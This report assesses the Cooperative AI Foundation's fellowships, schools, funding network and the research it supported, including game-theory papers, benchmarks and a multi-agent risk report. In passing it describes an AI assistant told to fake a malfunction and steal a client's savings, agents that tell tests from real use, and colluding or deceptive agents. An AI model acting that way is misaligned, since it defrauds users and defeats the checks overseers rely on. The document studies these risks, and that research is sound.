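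Only 18 of the 30 fellows' biographies name a PhD supervisor. Nine of those 18 fellows had a supervisor who had held or shared a CAIF grant. Vincent Conitzer, Foerster and Schroeder de Witt each supervised two of the nine, and Eugene Vinitsky, Sergey Levine and Ariel Procaccia each supervised one.

Three more had other links to CAIF, bringing the total to at least 12 of the 30. Chandler Smith was on its staff, Nathaniel Sauerberg had been a visiting scholar at FOCAL, and Zora Che had a MATS placement that CAIF paid for, according to the foundation. Six fellows, including these three, had taken part in MATS or were doing so around the time CAIF chose them.

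The summer school has the same pattern. Of the eight people who shared the awards at the 2026 school, four were PhD fellows (Sauerberg, Matīss Apinis, Akash Agrawal and Claude Formanek), and two, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, had been fellows in Cape Town. This could reflect who was there. CAIF does not say how many of the 45 participants were PhD fellows, but if 20 were, one would expect them to make up three or four of the eight winners.

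The seminar series also looks less open given the speakers' other roles. CAIF staff, PhD fellows and Cape Town mentors gave 11 of the 15 talks listed since June 2025. The other four speakers were Fernando Santos, Haifeng Xu, Manon Revel and Raphael Köster. Some of the mentors spoke before the Cape Town programme began, so they may have become involved through the seminar.

This could be a sign that recruiting people in stages works. Sauerberg spent a summer at the Center on Long-Term Risk, visited FOCAL, took part in MATS, became a PhD fellow, gave a seminar and then won prizes at the summer school. Different people made the decisions at several of these steps, so Sauerberg had to impress more than one group of judges. A field needs people who stay for years, and repeated support is one way to keep them. The leading groups in a small field would also naturally win the grants and train many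 of the best students.

The less favourable reading is that a small circle keeps funding people it already knows. Five of the eight outside lecturers in 2025 held CAIF grants, another advised the foundation, and Tang was a trustee. A student of one of these researchers would find it easier to learn what CAIF wanted and to get a convincing reference. CAIF uses outside reviewers for fellowship applications, but neither of its announcements mentions a rule for when an adviser or reviewer supervises an applicant.

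If CAIF's programmes helped newcomers advance, many people at entry level would come from outside the field and some would reach senior roles, whereas in a closed circle most senior people would have started in senior roles. The public evidence is consistent with CAIF being good at keeping people but bringing in few from other disciplines. The circle of people involved shows signs of widening, since none of the six guests whose talks CAIF described in 2026 was named as a project leader on its grant lists up to July 2025. But the 2026 school was for people already working in the area, so it could not do much to bring in newcomers.

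Some people took more than one of the roughly 245 places in the four schools, the two PhD cohorts and the Cape Town programme, so there were fewer participants than places.

### What became of participants

Summer school participants might show the largest effect, but they are the group with the least public information. CAIF's accounts give the size of the 2023 and 2024 summer schools but do not name the participants, so outsiders cannot match them to later jobs or papers. When introducing the first impact report, Tilli listed participant numbers and the 74% who reported being more motivated to pursue a career in the field, but no career outcomes.

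At least six of the first 16 PhD fellows were still visibly working on cooperative AI in 2026. Sauerberg, Formanek, Smith and Niklas Lauffer were on the seminar programme, Emanuel Tewolde wrote for CAIF's blog about comparing ways to get agents to cooperate, and Ratip Emin Berker helped to mentor the fellows in Cape Town. The other ten may also have carried on without appearing at CAIF's events. The count is a weak test of whether fellows stay in the field, because most were in the middle of a PhD on a related subject and those with stipends would have lost them by leaving.

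There is little sign that the contests brought people into the later programmes. None of the three Concordia prizewinners is among the 30 PhD fellows or the seminar speakers. This does not prove that the contest failed to recruit anyone, since the winners may not have wanted a fellowship and only one was described as a doctoral student. But CAIF's main aim for Concordia was to build a community, so one would expect at least some of the best entrants to appear again.

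The online course had at least one participant from an unrelated field. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* lists Tegan Green, who had worked in film and software design and had completed the course, on the team that ran the Cape Town programme. Green's job was to organise events, which a field also needs, rather than to do research.

Following up former participants would not be difficult. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, one person manually checked more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS, and found that over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. The author thought these repeat fellowships were inefficient, but called the result an indication rather than a conclusion. CAIF would have only about 96 people to trace from its first two schools, and it already has their names.

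### How much of the growth CAIF can claim

Even a complete list of careers would not show what people would have done without CAIF. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tried to estimate this effect for a comparable programme, in which newcomers work in small teams with a mentor for a few weeks and write up their results. It used surveys and tracked participants, and estimated that 5–10% plausibly became AI safety researchers who would otherwise not have joined the field. The camp spent roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each of these researchers, which implies about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant.

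CAIF's 2024 school and retreat cost up to about $3,800 per person, not counting staff time. If the school had the same success rate as the camp, each additional researcher would cost $38,000 to $76,000, two to three times as much as at the camp but less than three years of a full PhD stipend. At that rate, the first three schools, with about 160 places, would have produced eight to 16 additional researchers.

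The real number may well be lower. The school lasted only a few days, and the Cooperative AI Foundation reported that most people who came in 2024 had just started a PhD on a related topic or hoped to start one soon. People who have already chosen a subject are more likely to stay in it with or without a summer school. But a good week at the start of a PhD could change which problem a student works on for the next four years, and a count of new researchers would not show that.

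Some of the people CAIF supports also had other funding, as did the laboratory FOCAL. Ulichney already had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, and Smith had a grant from the Foresight Institute for work on the security of multi-agent systems. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, CAIF gave FOCAL $500,000, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, CAIF's own donor, gave another $3 million. CAIF paid one seventh of the total, and the laboratory would probably have opened without that money, though CAIF may have helped persuade the donor to contribute.

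Applications to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF)'s PhD fellowship rose by 35% in its second year, but this is weak evidence of CAIF's influence. Companies were deploying language-model agents during the same period, which gave researchers an obvious reason to study how agents interact, and accidents and attacks gave them another. In August 2026, CAIF published a post on the lessons of recent safety incidents involving several agents. A student who read about those incidents could have become interested without hearing of CAIF. If applications to other AI safety fellowships also rose by about 35%, then interest in cooperative AI grew no faster than interest in the rest of the field.

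CAIF could still have changed the direction of this growth. Suppose 100 students would have started work on multi-agent systems in a given year anyway, 20 of them on mixed-motive problems. If CAIF's course, fellowship rules and lectures raised the 20 to 30, the total would still be 100, but ten more people would be working on the problems CAIF considers most important. This may be the most plausible way for a small foundation to matter when interest is rising quickly. Asking applicants what they would work on without CAIF's support would help test whether this happened.

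### Views from outside the foundation

Most of the favourable opinions come from people connected to CAIF's programmes. On the Manifund appeal for the Cape Town fellowship, one supporter wrote that cooperative AI seemed "severely underfunded". Another praised the team but declared a conflict of interest as strategic director of the organising charity.

Money from other funders is better evidence, because they could have spent it elsewhere. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $30,000 for Cape Town. CAIF had pledged $100,000 on the condition that the organisers raise another $35,000, although the organisers expected CAIF to drop the condition. The partners in the 2026 joint call evidently thought the subject was worth millions. But a funder can believe that groups of AI agents are dangerous without having a view on whether CAIF's summer schools or fellowships work.

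In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger thezvi (2025) was more doubtful about FOCAL, arguing that sufficiently capable agents should be able to act as if they were one agent, so people should not need to work out the game theory for them in advance. Even if FOCAL found good answers, thezvi wrote, they might go "into the void" and have no effect. The blogger described cooperation between AI agents as worth thinking about and had low confidence in this assessment of FOCAL.

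According to thezvi, FOCAL replied that it also studies the period before AI becomes superintelligent, because the starting conditions may matter a great deal. This is a reasonable answer, because two agents that can read each other's code might agree to split ten coins evenly or nine to one, and either agreement could be stable. Being more capable does not by itself determine which one they choose. Caspar Oesterheld, now at Redwood Research, spoke about this problem at the 2026 summer school. Very capable agents might also find a good way to choose, which would make the research less important, but nobody can count on that yet.

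In the same post, thezvi objected more broadly to programmes that recruit people into AI safety, questioning why funders should spend more on finding people for good organisations that already lack money. The main exception was leadership and management, where people still seemed scarce. Such programmes, thezvi warned, could also end up training staff who make AI more powerful for the big laboratories.

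CAIF had unspent grant money in 2024, which partly answers the objection because it suggests that cooperative AI was short of suitable people and ideas rather than funds. That may have changed now that CAIF has stopped paying stipends to new fellows. If CAIF has more good applicants than it can support, the objection applies to cooperative AI too.

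## Research produced by grantees and fellows

By late 2026, researchers CAIF supported had published work on subjects ranging from trust between programs to AI agents that debate on people's behalf. It is hard to say how much credit CAIF deserves for this research, because most of the papers had several funders and many of the researchers already worked on cooperation.

CAIF has a reasonable claim to a paper that meets three conditions:

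- The paper acknowledges CAIF's funding.
- The work began after the award.
- The subject falls within the project or fellowship that CAIF paid for.

A paper can meet all three and still be one that the researchers would have written anyway. The conditions only remove the weakest claims.

### What the grant list shows

The Cooperative AI Foundation's December 2024 list includes selected outputs for ten of its 12 grants. The five grants the foundation added in July 2025 have none, which brings the total to ten of 17. The seven grants without listed outputs all started in 2024 or later, so most of those researchers had had little time to finish a paper.

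CAIF decides what to list, and not everything it lists meets the second condition. For example, it listed *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, a paper due to appear in the science journal PNAS, under Wolfram Barfuss's project in Bonn, although Barfuss was already working on the subject before the grant.

CAIF gave a £10,000 grant to Akbir Khan at University College London. Khan studied opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions partly to influence what other agents learn. The grant summary also mentions a faster version of some Melting Pot scenarios, but describes it as "related but independent work".

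An acknowledgement is weak evidence of any one funder's role when a paper has many funders. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) credits CAIF, eight other companies, foundations and research programmes, and two US military research bodies, but doesn't identify a particular grant. The researchers also thanked colleagues in the laboratories of Natasha Jaques and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who each lead a CAIF-funded project, so the money could have come from either project.

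### The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab

FOCAL, a lab at Carnegie Mellon University, received CAIF's first major grant, worth $500,000, for 2021 to 2025. Its director, Vincent Conitzer, is a computer scientist who was also a professor of economics and philosophy at Duke University, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Vincent Conitzer*. The lab's researchers have included Caspar Oesterheld, Vojtěch Kovařík, and two doctoral students who are CAIF fellows, Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker.

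FOCAL studies how game theory changes when the players are AI agents. For example, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that can tell how similar they are to each other. Each agent can choose to cooperate only with agents that are similar enough to it. An agent that switched to defecting would become less similar to the others and lose their cooperation, so it has a reason not to switch.

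FOCAL's papers regularly credit the same three funders: CAIF, CAIF's own main donor, and a fund belonging to Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The donor gave the lab six times as much as CAIF did, and outsiders cannot tell which papers CAIF's share paid for. It is also sometimes unclear whether the research began under this funding. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) credits all three funders, but one of the researchers, Emery Cooper, began the work at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

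### Paying to test an agent in advance

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens if one player can pay to simulate the other and see its move in advance. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. An honest assistant would earn a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble would share equally. But Bobble could instruct the assistant to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000.

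Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in isolation and find out whether it will cheat. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Bobble is honest | Bobble cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts Bobble** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice pays for the test** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

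Without the test, Alice walks away, because Bobble would earn far more by cheating than by being honest. The test helps, but it can't make Bobble completely honest. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would stop paying for tests, and Bobble could then cheat safely.

The two sides can instead settle into a pattern in which neither gains by changing what it does. Bobble earns 25 by being honest. Cheating earns 150, but only if Alice skips the test. If Alice skips it one time in six, cheating also earns 25 on average, so Bobble has no reason to cheat more often. The test costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 whenever Bobble cheats, so she breaks even on testing if Bobble cheats 7% of the time.

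Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Both would get nothing if Alice walked away. Alice loses the savings only when Bobble cheats and Alice skips the test, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

The same calculation gives the results for other prices:

| Price of the test | How often Alice tests | How often Bobble cheats | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 times in 6 | 1% | $23,750 |
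| $7,000 | 5 times in 6 | 7% | $16,250 |
| $15,000 | 5 times in 6 | 15% | $6,250 |
| $20,000 | 5 times in 6 | 20% | $0 |

A cheaper test makes Bobble cheat less. Alice still tests at the same rate, because that rate depends on what Bobble can gain by cheating. If the test costs more than $20,000, it is too expensive to support any cooperation.

Even a $7,000 test does not guarantee cooperation. If Alice expects Bobble to cheat more than 72% of the time, she would lose money on average by paying for the test, so she still walks away.

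Kovařík and colleagues proved that when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, sufficiently cheap simulation makes possible an outcome that is better for both players. In other games, simulation can hurt both. Suppose two people could start a profitable business together, and the first would keep their share in a password-protected account. The second would not normally risk guessing the password, because a wrong guess leads to prison. But if the second could cheaply simulate the first person's choice of password, they would steal the money. The first person expects this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on the profit.

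The results also assume that the simulation is always accurate, that Bobble cannot change the code afterwards, and that the assistant cannot tell a test from the real thing. Kovařík and colleagues warned that the last assumption may become harder to meet as agents become more capable.

This paper probably meets all three conditions for crediting CAIF. It acknowledges CAIF, it appeared two years after the award, and its subject is central to the lab's purpose. But Conitzer co-wrote a paper on commitment in games in 2006, and Oesterheld wrote in 2019 about programs that simulate each other. They would probably have worked on similar questions without FOCAL, though perhaps more slowly and without Kovařík.

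### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer's research on safe Pareto improvements also began before FOCAL. Nathaniel Sauerberg, who visited the lab and became a CAIF fellow in January 2025, has continued it with Oesterheld.

But removing the damage from a conflict can change how the agents behave. In the earlier example, where agents bargain over land for two owners, A and B, suppose the land is worth 10. If both agents insist on having it, they fight and each owner loses 3. If both give way, the owners split the land.

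| | B's agent insists | B's agent gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent insists** | −3, −3 | 10, 0 |
| **A's agent gives way** | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

The owners could agree that when both agents insist, they will toss a coin for the land instead of fighting. Each would then get 5 on average from that outcome. But insisting would become the better choice whatever the other agent did, so both agents would always insist and the owners would always toss the coin. An owner whose agent would have won the land outright would now get it only half the time. That owner would be worse off, so the change isn't safe.

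Oesterheld and Conitzer originally proposed giving the agents new goals. If both agents consider the coin toss as bad as the fight, they bargain exactly as before. When the agents would have fought, their owners toss a coin instead, and even the loser gets 0 rather than −3.

This works only if each owner can trust that the other has really changed their agent's goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore looks at promises that others can check after the game. In one version, what a player promises to do depends on what it would have done by default. For example, the owners could show each other how their agents would have bargained, and promise to toss a coin if the result would have been a fight. An owner who fought anyway would visibly break the promise. Players still need to reveal their default behaviour convincingly, which should be easier for a program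 than for a person.

The paper appeared in May 2025, four months after CAIF announced the fellowship, so Sauerberg very likely started the work before the announcement. CAIF's support for FOCAL may have contributed more than the fellowship did.

Few people work on safe Pareto improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld noted that they had found relatively little earlier research on the subject. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (November 2026) cites at least four earlier papers on the idea, and Oesterheld co-wrote three of them.

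### Training agents to handle unfamiliar partners

Niklas Lauffer, another fellow from the first cohort, worked on finding weaknesses in agents that have to cooperate. In a game such as chess, developers can improve a program by training an opponent to beat it. This works badly when the players share a goal, because the easiest way to lower a partner's score is to sabotage the task. If two agents are cooking together, one could make the other fail by throwing every plate on the floor, but the other would learn nothing useful.

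*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a training method that keeps the adversary's behaviour rational. In the kitchen, the adversary might always pass plates on the left, which would make sense with a partner who expected it. If the tested agent can only take plates from the right, its failure reveals a real weakness. Lauffer's team used the method to make agents more robust, find situations in which they fail, and train agents with different styles of play.

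The paper lists five sources of funding, including Lauffer's CAIF fellowship and a US National Science Foundation fellowship. Lauffer started the PhD in 2021 and was well into it when CAIF's support began, so the paper would probably have appeared anyway. In an interview for CAIF's *Fellows' Spotlight*, Lauffer said the best part of the fellowship was the community, which provided feedback and new ideas. This suggests that CAIF may still have improved the research.

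Lauffer's CV also lists SWE-Bench Pro, a test of how well AI agents carry out long software engineering tasks. That work isn't obviously about cooperative AI, so CAIF has no clear claim to it, even if Lauffer held the fellowship at the time.

CAIF's grant to Eugene Vinitsky at New York University also concerns unfamiliar partners. Vinitsky proposed training an agent on a varied set of strategies so that it could work out a new partner's habits in a few interactions. The agent would prefer strategies with short descriptions, because these are easier to learn and coordinate on. Vinitsky planned to use a version of Diplomacy to test whether the agent could form stable coalitions with strangers without letting them exploit it.

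Claude Formanek's *Molten Pot* tests whether agents can learn to interact with others using only records of past games. This is useful when practising on real people would be too risky or expensive. The benchmark covers five Melting Pot games and 47 scenarios, with about a terabyte of recorded play. In the easiest setting, the agent meets the same kinds of partner throughout. In the next, it must handle partners from many scenarios without being told which ones it is facing. In the hardest, it faces a social change that was absent from the training data.

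Formanek's team tried four standard learning methods. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), existing methods could score well but often failed when the social situation changed, for example when agents switched roles or a partner demanded more cooperation before cooperating in return.

Formanek had already worked on this kind of learning before the fellowship. In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024), Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues criticised researchers in the area for testing their methods inconsistently, which made progress hard to judge. Molten Pot differs from earlier multi-agent benchmarks of this kind mainly in using games with mixed motives, whereas the earlier ones used only games in which all the agents share a goal. CAIF's fellowship rules favour mixed-motive projects, so the foundation may have steered an established line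 of research towards the questions it cares about.

### Two projects from Cape Town

CAIF can more plausibly claim credit for research that began during the Cape Town fellowship. Akash Kundu, one of the fellows, applied FOCAL's idea about similar agents to language models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that "similarity signals can induce cooperation" among them.

One possible reason is that an agent may expect a similar agent to make the same choice. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects). If the other agent makes the same choice with probability *q*, the expected payoffs are:

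- cooperate: 3*q*
- defect: *q* + 5(1 − *q*)

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because neither agent's choice causes the other's.

The paper drew on three CAIF programmes. The Cape Town fellowship evidently supported Kundu and Samuel Brown, the PhD fellowship supported Tewolde and Berker, and Tewolde, Berker and Conitzer also credited CAIF directly. The paper is the best example so far of CAIF's programmes bringing people together on new research, though FOCAL's other two funders also contributed. The researchers wrote most of the code and developed many of the theoretical results with help from a language model. Such help may make three months a more realistic length for this kind of project.

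Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built the debating tool Habermolt in the same programme. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each user has an agent that interviews them, records what it learns, and joins debates in which it is confident about the user's view. The agents propose statements that the group might accept, and each agent ranks all the proposals. The platform combines the rankings to choose a winner. Users can correct what their agent said, and the platform then recalculates the result.

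In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys explain what went wrong at each stage. In a debate on banning social media for under-15s, an interviewer could push a parent towards a ban by asking about children's mental health, or away from it by asking whether the state should control what teenagers do online. The ranking process favoured bland statements that nobody objected to but might not be useful. Someone could also manipulate the result by sending several agents.

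Getting users to come back and correct their agents turned out to be at least as hard as the technical problems. Low and Duys tried sending emails that highlighted the position each user was most likely to disagree with. If people never correct their agents, the agents may express the views of the underlying language model, and a debate with thousands of participants could have little variety.

Low and Duys describe Habermolt as the first system of its kind open to the public, though proposals for similar systems go back at least to 2018. They built it during a placement that CAIF helped to fund, and CAIF's research director, Lewis Hammond, co-wrote the paper. Without the fellowship, the project might well have happened later or not at all.

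### The report on multi-agent risks

CAIF also does its own research. Its largest publication is a report from February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which sorts failures into three types:

- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents want the same result but fail to achieve it together, such as two delivery robots that keep stepping aside in the same direction.
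- **Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals end up with a worse result than they could have reached, such as two negotiators that carry out threats against each other.
- **Collusion** occurs when agents cooperate in a way that harms others, such as pricing programs that keep prices high.

The report also identifies seven factors that can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | What can go wrong |
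|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A good deal fails because one side cannot prove what it knows |
| Network effects | An error spreads from one agent to many others |
| Selection pressures | Competition or training favours aggressive or deceptive agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep reacting to one another until the system gets out of control |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats |
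| Emergent agency | A group develops goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the connections between agents |

Hammond and colleagues used case studies to illustrate the types of failure and the risk factors. They contrasted their approach with earlier work that mostly treated the problem as competition between companies or countries. The classification gives researchers a checklist but no estimate of how likely each failure is.

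Hammond had more than 25 co-authors on the report, including three leaders of CAIF-funded projects (Conitzer, Michael Wellman and Christian Schroeder de Witt), CAIF trustee Gillian Hadfield, and CAIF advisers Joel Leibo and Kate Larson. Their breadth of expertise makes the report more authoritative, but support for it from them or their institutions isn't independent evidence of its influence.

CAIF used a draft of the report to influence European policy before publishing it. In 2024 it joined the consultation on the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to help developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act. It presented a short version of the report and took part in drafting the Code through the working groups on classifying and reducing risks. CAIF said in its 2024 accounts that later versions of the Code's risk classification included most of its additions on multi-agent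 risks.

This is the most concrete policy influence CAIF has reported, though it rests on CAIF's own account, which covers only the classification. Listing a risk does not by itself require developers to test for it. Comparing CAIF's suggested wording with each draft and the final Code would show how much of it was adopted and whether it led to any specific duties.

The report also helped to inspire the joint funding call of 2026. This is weak evidence of the report's influence, because the Cooperative AI Foundation was one of the funders. Google DeepMind and ARIA, whose own papers also inspired the call, might have backed it without the report.

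### How far the work has travelled

The research has appeared in good venues. Kovařík and colleagues' paper went through review at IJCAI and the 2024 paper on program equilibria at AAAI, both leading AI conferences. Molten Pot and *HABERMOLT* were on the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which includes workshops as well as the main conference. Acceptance at a conference is evidence of quality, but it doesn't show that other people use the results.

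Citations show that researchers are building on some of this work. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026) cites CAIF's risk report, FOCAL's paper on similar agents and the 2020 agenda. Other recent citations come from people already connected to CAIF, including Kundu's team and Sauerberg. A citation count that excluded papers by CAIF's grantees, fellows and advisers would measure reach better than the total does.

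There is less evidence that AI companies have used the results. None of these papers reports that a developer has adopted its method, and some of the theory would need more work before anyone could apply it. For example, a company that wanted to let customers test its agent, as Bobble did, would have to prove, without revealing trade secrets, that it was running the code they had tested.

The ideas may reach companies sooner through the researchers they hire than through papers. After finishing the PhD in 2026, Lauffer planned to join Google DeepMind to work on the safety of language-model agents that act in the real world, and described interaction between agents as a critical part of that work.
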